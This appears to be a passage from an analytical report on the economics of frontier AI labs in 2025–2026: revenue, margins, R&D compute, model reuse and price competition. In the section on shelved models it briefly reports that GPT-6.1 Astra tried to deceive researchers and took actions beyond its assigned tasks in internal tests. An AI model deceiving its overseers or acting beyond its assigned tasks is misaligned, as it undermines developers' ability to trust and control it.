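Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was about $40 billion larger, at $60.4 billion, mainly because of the same kind of revaluation as Anthropic's.

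Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. If those payments came to about $17 billion, OpenAI took in about 77 cents for every dollar it paid Microsoft. Anthropic took in about 62 cents for every dollar it spent on computing that year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI also buys computing elsewhere and some of its payments to Microsoft may have been for other things. Still, Anthropic did not look healthier than OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI's accounts for that year are a weak guide to how it will do once its revenue grows.

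The 2026 figures come from a Wall Street Journal report on what OpenAI told investors in November, except for second-quarter revenue, which comes from Bloomberg by way of 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) cites the Journal's figures for operating losses, which were $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that these are adjusted losses, which exclude $2.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter.

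| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted costs | 9.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted operating result | 2.2 | 2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's margin improved because its revenue grew faster than its losses. But its costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra cost. Anthropic's costs rose by 94 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay.

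Companies and their bankers can revise figures like these before a formal filing. Mowshowitz quoted an early Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter margin at 11%. The amendment put it at 15%, a difference of about $700 million.

Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI made money on inference. The company's losses don't show whether he was right, because they include the cost of developing models. The best outside evidence is an estimate for the months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model.

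### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so Sevilla and colleagues treated everything it sold between GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and GPT-5.2's release that December as one bundle. They used press reports of OpenAI's revenue and spending to estimate what the bundle earned and what it cost to run. Their January 2026 estimates were roughly as follows.

| August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
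|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference | −3.2 |
| Gross profit | 2.9 |
| Staff | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −2.2 |
| Offices, legal and administration | −0.2 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

The gross margin was 48%, so on this estimate OpenAI made money on inference, though not enough to cover its other running costs. Sevilla and colleagues then compared the gross profit with OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months before GPT-5's launch, about $5 billion. The gross profit had covered 58% of that spending by the time GPT-5's successor arrived. At the same rate, covering all of it would have taken about seven months.

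The March correction, which concerns the cost of free users' computing in the sales and marketing line, cannot by itself bring gross profit closer to $5 billion. If the inference line had left out that cost, moving it into inference would lower gross profit. If both lines had counted it, removing the duplicate from sales and marketing would improve the operating result but leave gross profit at $2.9 billion.

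The choice to count four months of research spending is more debatable. Some of the work on GPT-5 began earlier, which would raise its cost, and some of the spending before its launch went into later models, which would lower it. A model also keeps earning revenue after its successor appears, but the bundle credits that revenue to the successor. The estimate therefore suggests that four months was too short for a model to earn back its development cost at OpenAI's margin and rate of spending, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 lost money.

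Anthropic did much better on the same test in 2026. Its gross profit for the first half of the year was $13.9 billion. Its entire computing bill for the previous six months, including the cost of serving customers, was about $5 billion. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of $2.9 billion for staff in the whole of 2025 brings the total to about $8 billion. The models Anthropic sold in early 2026 earned back their development cost with a good deal to spare, so *G*/*C* was probably well above 1, compared with below 1 for GPT-5 half a year earlier.

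OpenAI is probably still making money on inference too. Its monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2 times what it was when GPT-5 was its top model. Its inference costs would have had to grow more than fourfold over the same period to use up that revenue. Price cuts such as the 80% reduction for GPT-5.6 Luna raise costs relative to revenue, because OpenAI must serve many more tokens to earn the same amount. But the cost of producing each token was also falling, so a fourfold rise seems unlikely.

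### Free users and flat-rate subscriptions

OpenAI's margin depends much more than Anthropic's on how the company accounts for free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and a little over 100 million customers were paying OpenAI by the end of September. If each of the other 900 million cost 50 cents a month to serve, the total would be $1.35 billion a quarter. Counting that as marketing instead of a cost of revenue would raise OpenAI's third-quarter gross margin by 13.5 percentage points.

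Advertising covers little of this so far. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, as Landymore reports. That is about $1.10 a year for each user who doesn't pay.

Flat-rate subscriptions create a different difficulty, because each subscriber pays the same however many tokens they use. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $200 a month, the price of Anthropic's most expensive individual plan. If nine cost $20 each to serve and one runs agents all day at a cost of $1,000, the lab spends $1,180 a month and keeps a margin of 41%. If a second subscriber starts doing the same, the cost rises to $2,160 and the lab loses $160 a month on the group, although its prices and its cost per token have not changed.

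Labs limit this risk by capping use and charging for anything above the cap. Anthropic is also less exposed to it, since subscriptions made up only 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and metered use made up the rest. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now provide about half of its revenue. If most of that growth is in metered use, OpenAI's margin will depend less on how much its subscribers and free users use its models.

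### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the lab spends $30 on serving the customer. The lab has $50 left under either method, but it reports $100 of revenue under the first and $80 under the second.

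| How the lab counts the sale | Revenue | Cost of serving | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, with the partner's share as marketing | $100 | $30 | 70% |
| In full, with the partner's share as a cost of serving | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| Only the lab's own share | $80 | $30 | 62.5% |

The lab keeps $50 in all three cases. Comparing the gross margins of two labs that use different methods can therefore produce an error of 20 percentage points in this example, even if neither lab has done anything improper.

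Counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, makes a large difference to OpenAI's figures. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), attributed the gap to the earlier figure's use of this method. If the same proportion held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's method would have been about $14 billion instead of $10 billion. The partners' share would also have counted as a cost, so OpenAI's loss would have been the same, but its adjusted margin would have been −78% instead of −109%. Anthropic's lead in revenue would have shrunk from 70% to about 20%.

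### The line between serving and research

Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 that it did not include in its cost of revenue. Most of this probably went on developing models, but dividing computing costs between development and serving is partly a matter of judgement. Labs need spare chips for the busiest hours, test models that are already on sale, and often let researchers use serving chips at night.

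If Anthropic moved a quarter of that $6.5 billion into the cost of revenue, its gross margin would fall from 85% to 75%. Moving all of it would lower the margin to 45%. Changing how it counts spare chips would probably matter less on its own. DeepSeek would have spent 23% more if it had paid around the clock for the chips it used in its busiest hour, and the same percentage increase in Anthropic's cost of revenue would lower its margin by only about three points.

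A lab's reported margin also depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, because it rented nearly all its computing, and rent counts as an expense immediately. It now plans to buy some chips. A lab that buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years pays the cash at the start but records an expense of only $2 billion a year. If renting the same chips would have cost $3 billion a year, buying them improves its reported margin but leaves it with $7 billion less cash after the first year. The saving is real only if the chips stay useful for long enough. If newer chips mean they are no longer worth running after three years, the lab still has $4 billion of their cost to write off.

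## What it costs to keep developing new models

Developing new models probably used most of the computing that Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026. A lab runs many experiments for each model it sells, and customers use only the finished model.

### The work behind a new model

Researchers start by training small models to test changes to the design, data or training method. They repeat the promising tests at larger scales, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also use existing models to write training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and filter out the poor examples.

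In pretraining, the lab trains a large model on trillions of tokens of text and code to predict the next token. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. The lab then trains it on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times. Before release, staff test the model's abilities and safety. A run can fail at any stage because hardware breaks, training becomes unstable or the result isn't good enough to sell.

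Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn the arithmetic in a training run into dollars:

cost = *F*/(3,600 × *P* × *u*) × price per chip-hour

Here *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *P* is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and *u* is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves. Nvidia's H800 has a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁴ operations cost about $2.2 million if the chips run at 25% of their maximum and $11.2 million if they run at 5%. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and much lower rates for reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes to generating attempts one token at a time. A lab that moves work from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore pay several times as much for each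 operation.

Computing costs more than staff. According to Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff in the first nine months of 2025. For Z.ai, the ratio was about 2.5 to 1 in the first half of that year.

### Final training runs are a small part of the bill

Denain and Wu compared each lab's R&D compute with the cost of its final training runs, the ones that produced released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese labs, they took R&D compute from stock market filings and applied the formula above to models released about a quarter later. The last two columns follow from their results.

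| Lab | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

The labs spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long, well-planned run does. OpenAI's figure is also two years old, and the growth of reinforcement learning since then may have raised or lowered the share.

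A lab that follows the leader should need fewer experiments. The leader has to test many plausible ideas at scale to find the few that work. A follower can learn which ones worked from published papers and rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because researchers then know where to concentrate. If a follower could have skipped every experiment, it could have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

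Actual followers have not come close to that. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the theory, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could only estimate its training cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on them. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives almost the same figure for MiniMax's spending on R&D compute, $142 million, but for only nine months of the period. If a full year cost a third more, the share with Hailuo included would be about 17%.

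Epoch AI has also pointed out that leading labs can copy too, since they read the academic literature and can study open-weight models. The followers' real advantage in these figures is their lower total spending. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, regardless of how they divided the money.

### How fast the bill is growing

Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Even if it spends no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its total for 2026 will be $28.7 billion, 4.2 times the estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent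 about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

These totals include serving customers. Few labs disclose how they split their computing, but the available figures put most of it in development.

| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Computing to serve customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
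| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | About $6.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | About 73% |

The Chinese labs' shares are high mainly because their sales were low. Anthropic's 2026 figures are based on the assumption that all computing outside the cost of revenue was for development. If the two periods are comparable, Anthropic's R&D compute rose to 3.2 times its 2025 rate, while its revenue rose to 7.2 times its 2025 rate.

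Part of the increase comes from higher chip prices. Epoch AI estimated in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026, and it named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of the chip shortage.

Labs cannot keep quadrupling their computing capacity every year for long. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the industry built chips and data centres. To keep quadrupling, the world's annual investment in them would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

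This supports Amodei's expectation that each model will eventually stop costing several times as much as the one before. But the limit is several years away, and by then the annual bill could be many times today's. OpenAI's forecast shows only a modest slowdown. Its data centres used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and if its "low double-digit" target for 2027 means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

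Training runs are nearing a limit on their length. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a lab would do better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. To keep scaling up, labs would then have to use more chips at once. A run of a given size would use the same number of chip-hours, and so cost the same in rent, but the lab would need to secure a larger cluster before starting.

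### Several releases from one base model

A lab can build several releases from one base model, without repeating pretraining, by giving it more reinforcement learning, newer data or training for a particular job. Suppose pretraining costs $400 million and the further training for each release costs $100 million. Five releases from one base model would cost $900 million, or $180 million each. Repeating pretraining for every release would raise the total to $2.5 billion.

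Labs rarely disclose which of their models share a base, but the release dates suggest that many do. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). If the longest runs will take nine months in 2027, they take about six now, so OpenAI could not have pretrained a new model of that size between September and October. It must have reused a base model or had several long runs going at once, and reuse is much cheaper. Denain and Wu also think that the models labs sell privately to particular customers probably involve a small amount of extra training on the "same backbones" as the public ones.

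Reuse saves less than this example suggests, because final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Halving the compute used for those runs would have reduced the total by only about 5%. Most of the cost depends on how much research a lab chooses to do in a year, rather than on how many models it releases.

Sharing research across models also gives a lab longer to recover its money. If three successive models draw on the same $5 billion of research, and each is the lab's leading model for about four months, as GPT-5 was for OpenAI, the lab has about a year to earn the money back. Four months alone looks far too short to recover that much.

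### The cost of a model that never goes on sale

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not quite meet the bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. According to Gangwar, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

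A safety failure found this late is expensive because the lab has already paid for the experiments, the training and much of the testing. OpenAI has not published the model's cost. Denain and Wu count a training run as final only if the model was released, so this model's training would not qualify.

If a lab abandons a fraction *f* of its models after paying for them, each one it does sell has to earn

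*C*/(1 − *f*)

to cover the full development cost, where *C* is the cost of one model. If it shelves one in five, the others must earn 25% more. This assumes that nothing from the shelved model is of any use, which is too pessimistic for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and could have reused the base model, the training data and the lessons from the failed tests. In that case the main loss was a month or so of sales of a better model, together with whatever training OpenAI had to redo.

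### Whether AI research makes development cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, just as they reduce the cost of running one. Labs behind the frontier can use these gains to spend less on training. The leading labs have used them to build more capable models, and their spending has kept rising.

AI systems that do research could have a larger effect. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted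 the evidence because publishing it could "accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks followers could save a good deal of research by learning what it knows.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. He argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and that METR's figure gives AI the credit for the results. He uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

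progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *K*⁰·⁴⁵

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is R&D compute. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on them. The same equation can show what automation would do to the bill. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour.

| What the lab does with its R&D compute | Pace of progress | R&D compute bill |
|---|---|---|
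| Cuts it until progress returns to the old pace | Unchanged | 57% lower |
| Keeps it the same | 1.46 times as fast | Unchanged |
| Doubles it | Twice as fast | Twice as high |

Automation could therefore cut the cost of a given improvement by more than half. But doubling the labour also makes an extra dollar of computing 1.46 times as productive, and that return falls to its old level only once the lab has doubled its computing too. A lab that used the saving to spend less would also fall behind a rival that spent more. While labs are competing, automated research will more likely speed up progress and raise spending than make development cheaper.

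AI agents that do research also need computing. The value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, measured at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12% of its computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. At Anthropic's average rate of spending on that computing in the first half of the year, 12% comes to about $30 million a week. If that amount also doubled every month, it would reach $240 million a week after three months and, if nothing else changed, increase the whole R&D compute bill by 84%.

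List prices overstate what this work costs a lab with idle chips, because the lab pays only to produce the tokens. They are a fairer measure when computing capacity is scarce, because the lab could have sold the same tokens to customers.

### Gross profit against development cost

A lab covers its current development from its own sales if its gross profit exceeds what it is spending on the next models. For computing, it is possible to test this without knowing how a lab divides its chips between customers and research. Let *R* be revenue, *S* the computing used to serve customers and *D* the R&D compute. If serving costs consist only of computing, gross profit is *R* − *S*, and

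*R* − *S* > *D* is the same as *R*/(*S* + *D*) > 1

The ratio on the right is Anthropic's compute efficiency, so a figure above 1 means that sales cover the cost of both kinds of computing. OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is based on the assumption that it spends its planned $50 billion evenly over the year.

| | Revenue | All computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
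| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.3 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16 billion | $0.82 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | About $12.5 billion | About $0.80 |

Anthropic now passes this test comfortably. It had $14.4 billion left after paying for computing in those nine months, but its staff, sales and other expenses, including share-based pay and donations, came to $15.7 billion. OpenAI fails the test however it divides its computing. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Its computing bill was tripling too, so the ratio between the two hardly moved.

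If Anthropic's computing bill keeps quadrupling every year, its revenue has to grow 41% a quarter to keep pace. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing. If revenue growth slowed to a doubling each year while computing costs kept quadrupling, that $1.72 would fall below $1 in about nine months.

Earning back each model's own cost is an easier condition to meet while development spending is rising, and the models Anthropic sold in early 2026 met it comfortably.

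Whether OpenAI's gross profit covers the cost of developing its models depends on how long before the sales it spent the money. If 60% of its computing goes to research, as at Anthropic in 2025, serving customers would have cost $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would leave a gross profit of $5 billion, a 50% margin, which is close to the estimate for GPT-5. If OpenAI developed its models about a year before selling them, when its R&D compute cost about $2.4 billion a quarter, the gross profit is about twice the development cost. With a six-month gap, it is about 1.2 times the cost, and staff costs could easily use up the difference. With no gap, it is only two-thirds of the cost.

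OpenAI has not published the gap, its R&D share for 2026 or its spending on each model. It is also unclear how much research carries over from one model to the next, or how much OpenAI lost on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing. Those reports would show the share used for research, but outsiders would still have to guess which models the research was for.

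## How long a better model can command a higher price

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the cheaper model performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. A lab has to earn back a model's cost while customers will still pay extra for it, and in 2026 that period was often short.

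### Why competition can push prices down to cost

Suppose two labs have each spent $5 billion on equally good models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9, take most of its customers and still make $7 per million. The first lab is then better off charging $8 than losing those customers, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2. Neither lab can recover its $5 billion by refusing a sale, so that spending doesn't keep the price up. But a lab that expects to sell its next model for only what it costs to serve has no reason to spend another $5 billion on it.

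A lab with a better model can charge more. Let *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ be the shares of tasks that an ordinary model and a better one complete, and let *H* be the cost of a failed task, such as an engineer's time to redo it. If the ordinary model costs *p*ₐ per task, a customer should be willing to pay up to

*p*ᵦ = *p*ₐ + (*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ)*H*

for the better one. If the better model completes 90% of tasks instead of 80%, and a failure costs $50, it is worth $5 more per task. That premium does not depend on what the lab spent on development. It shrinks whenever the ordinary model improves or gets cheaper, even if the better model stays the same.

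Switching costs can also protect a price. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month and could halve its bill by moving to another lab. If testing and rewriting its prompts costs $20,000, it needs four months to recover that money. The move isn't worth it if its current lab will probably match the rival within weeks. But many developers can switch almost for free, and Woolf finds it hard to tell new models apart in use except by subjective impressions.

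Scarce computing capacity also discourages price cuts. A lab whose chips are all in use cannot take on a rival's customers, so cutting prices would only reduce its revenue from existing customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Labs can also reserve capacity for the customers who will pay most. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and OpenAI offers one on the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the extra price covers the higher cost of producing faster answers.

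### The price contest of summer 2026

DeepSeek's V4 Flash was already popular with developers when OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on June 26. V4 Flash had launched in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads. At those prices, the agent task from the earlier sections costs about 4 cents. It cost 90 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest new model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle model, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price.

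Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 four days later at $2/$10/$0.20, which it described as a temporary launch price. On July 24 it released Claude Opus 5 at $5/$25/$0.50, half the input and output price of Fable 5. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on most benchmarks in Anthropic's data, though Woolf found that users' opinions were more mixed.

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after launch, while such cuts often come months after, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on both American labs. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task supports that explanation, since Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, as Woolf points out.

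OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency. It gives figures for two gains, a 20% fall in serving costs and a 15% rise in token-generation efficiency. Even if both applied in full to Luna, they would lower its cost by only about 30%, so competition probably explains much of the remaining 50 percentage points.

In August the price cuts reached larger models. Anthropic made Sonnet 5's launch price permanent on August 10. On August 21 OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Sol from $5/$30 to $4/$20 for three months. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* links that cut to competition from Anthropic and Chinese labs.

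The new flagships of early September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both cost $10/$50. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10/$0.20, half the discounted price of the previous Sol, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, in Woolf's judgement, and despite its low price OpenAI replaced it after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same input and output prices and half the cache price.

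GPT-6 Luna also came out on September 22, at $0.10/$0.50/$0.01. The agent task would cost 8.5 cents on it, twice as much as on V4 Flash at DeepSeek's April prices. Three months earlier, OpenAI's smallest model had cost 21 times as much as DeepSeek's.

Neither of the summer's temporary discounts was followed by a price increase while the competition lasted. Anthropic kept its discount, and OpenAI released a Sol model at half the price a month after announcing its own discount. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported in October that Google planned to raise Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price to $4/$20 on December 1, the same price Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5.

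Labs have matched each other's list prices at several levels, including $10/$50 and then $8/$40 for the flagships. In the simple theory above, prices would be both equal and close to cost. But Anthropic's gross margin was at least 42% in the third quarter, so its prices were still well above cost. Limited capacity could explain this, because neither lab could have served all of the other's customers.

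### How soon a cheaper model catches up

The table shows how long three flagships were on sale before their own developers released a cheaper model of about the same ability.

| Flagship | Price | Cheaper model | Price | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 5 to 8 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 21 days |
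| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | 26 days |

Most of the evidence that these models are nearly equal comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that Sol "nearly matches" Astra on coding, computer use and professional work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis placed Sol one point below Astra on its index, at less than a quarter of Astra's cost per task.

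A lab has good reasons to undercut its own flagship. If Anthropic had held back Opus 5.5 to protect Fable 5.1, some customers would have moved to OpenAI's cheaper models. A smaller model also costs less to run, so the lab can charge less for it and keep the same percentage margin. But the lab then makes less profit on each task. With the same token counts, the agent task costs customers $4.75 on Fable 5.1 and $2.40 on Opus 5.5, so at equal margins Anthropic would make about half as much from it on Opus 5.5.

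Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but they matter more for the eventual price because once they do, any host can sell that level of ability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate of its own was three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly.

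A separate calculation gives a similar lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then. The calculation therefore measures how long an existing ability stays exclusive to closed models, and gives little indication of how long open-weight developers will need to reach Fable's level.

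The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A British government institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the benchmark WeirdML, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understated open models' lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the real lag is closer to eight months than to four. The same analysis notes that private tests could overstate the lag, because some firms that host open-weight models run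 them badly, which lowers their scores.

### Amazon's Ergo and the value of a higher pass rate

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, on December 1, 2026. In the results Amazon (2026) published, Ergo's ranking depended on the test. On DeepSWE, a public software engineering benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of the training data, Ergo passed 65.4%, behind Opus 5.5 (85.3%) and Astra (80.8%).

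Ergo was only weeks behind on DeepSWE, because Claude Fable 5.2 (75.2%), the one closed model that beat it in Amazon's comparison, was a very recent release. On the private tasks it was at least three months behind, since Astra had been on sale since September 3. Ergo did beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model until the summer. Its 20-point deficit to Opus is more convincing because Amazon's tasks might be expected to favour Amazon's model.

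Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on that test. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 and that Ergo finished about 3.5 times as fast. The cost ratio implies that Opus cost about $14 per task. Dividing cost by pass rate gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and about $16.50 for Opus.

Counting the cost of failures changes the comparison. Ergo fails 20 more tasks in every hundred than Opus and saves about $12.70 on each task it attempts. The formula above then gives a break-even point of

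*H* = 12.69/(0.853 − 0.654) ≈ $64

Opus is the better purchase if a failure costs more than about $60, or half an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Ergo is usually the better choice for a company whose automatic tests catch failures at once, but probably not for one that finds out a week later, when other work depends on the faulty code.

Customers can also combine the two. If a company tries Ergo first and gives Opus only the tasks that Ergo fails, the average cost is

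1.41 + 0.346 × 14.10 = $6.29

This is 55% less than using Opus for everything, and the final pass rate should be at least as high. Anthropic would receive $4.88 per task instead of $14.10. A cheaper model can therefore take most of the revenue from a better one without matching its performance, as long as customers can detect failures cheaply.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the Java developer Adam Bien ran the same podcast transcript through an agent that finds links and writes a summary, once with Opus and once with Ergo. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo between 21 and 35 cents, depending on how much text Ergo wrote to its cache. Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo 20. Opus also asked before including a personal topic and suggested improvements to the prompts. Bien thought these advantages were worth three to five times the cost. Ergo saved him at most 83 cents an episode, which is less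 than the cost of a minute of his time at an engineer's rate.

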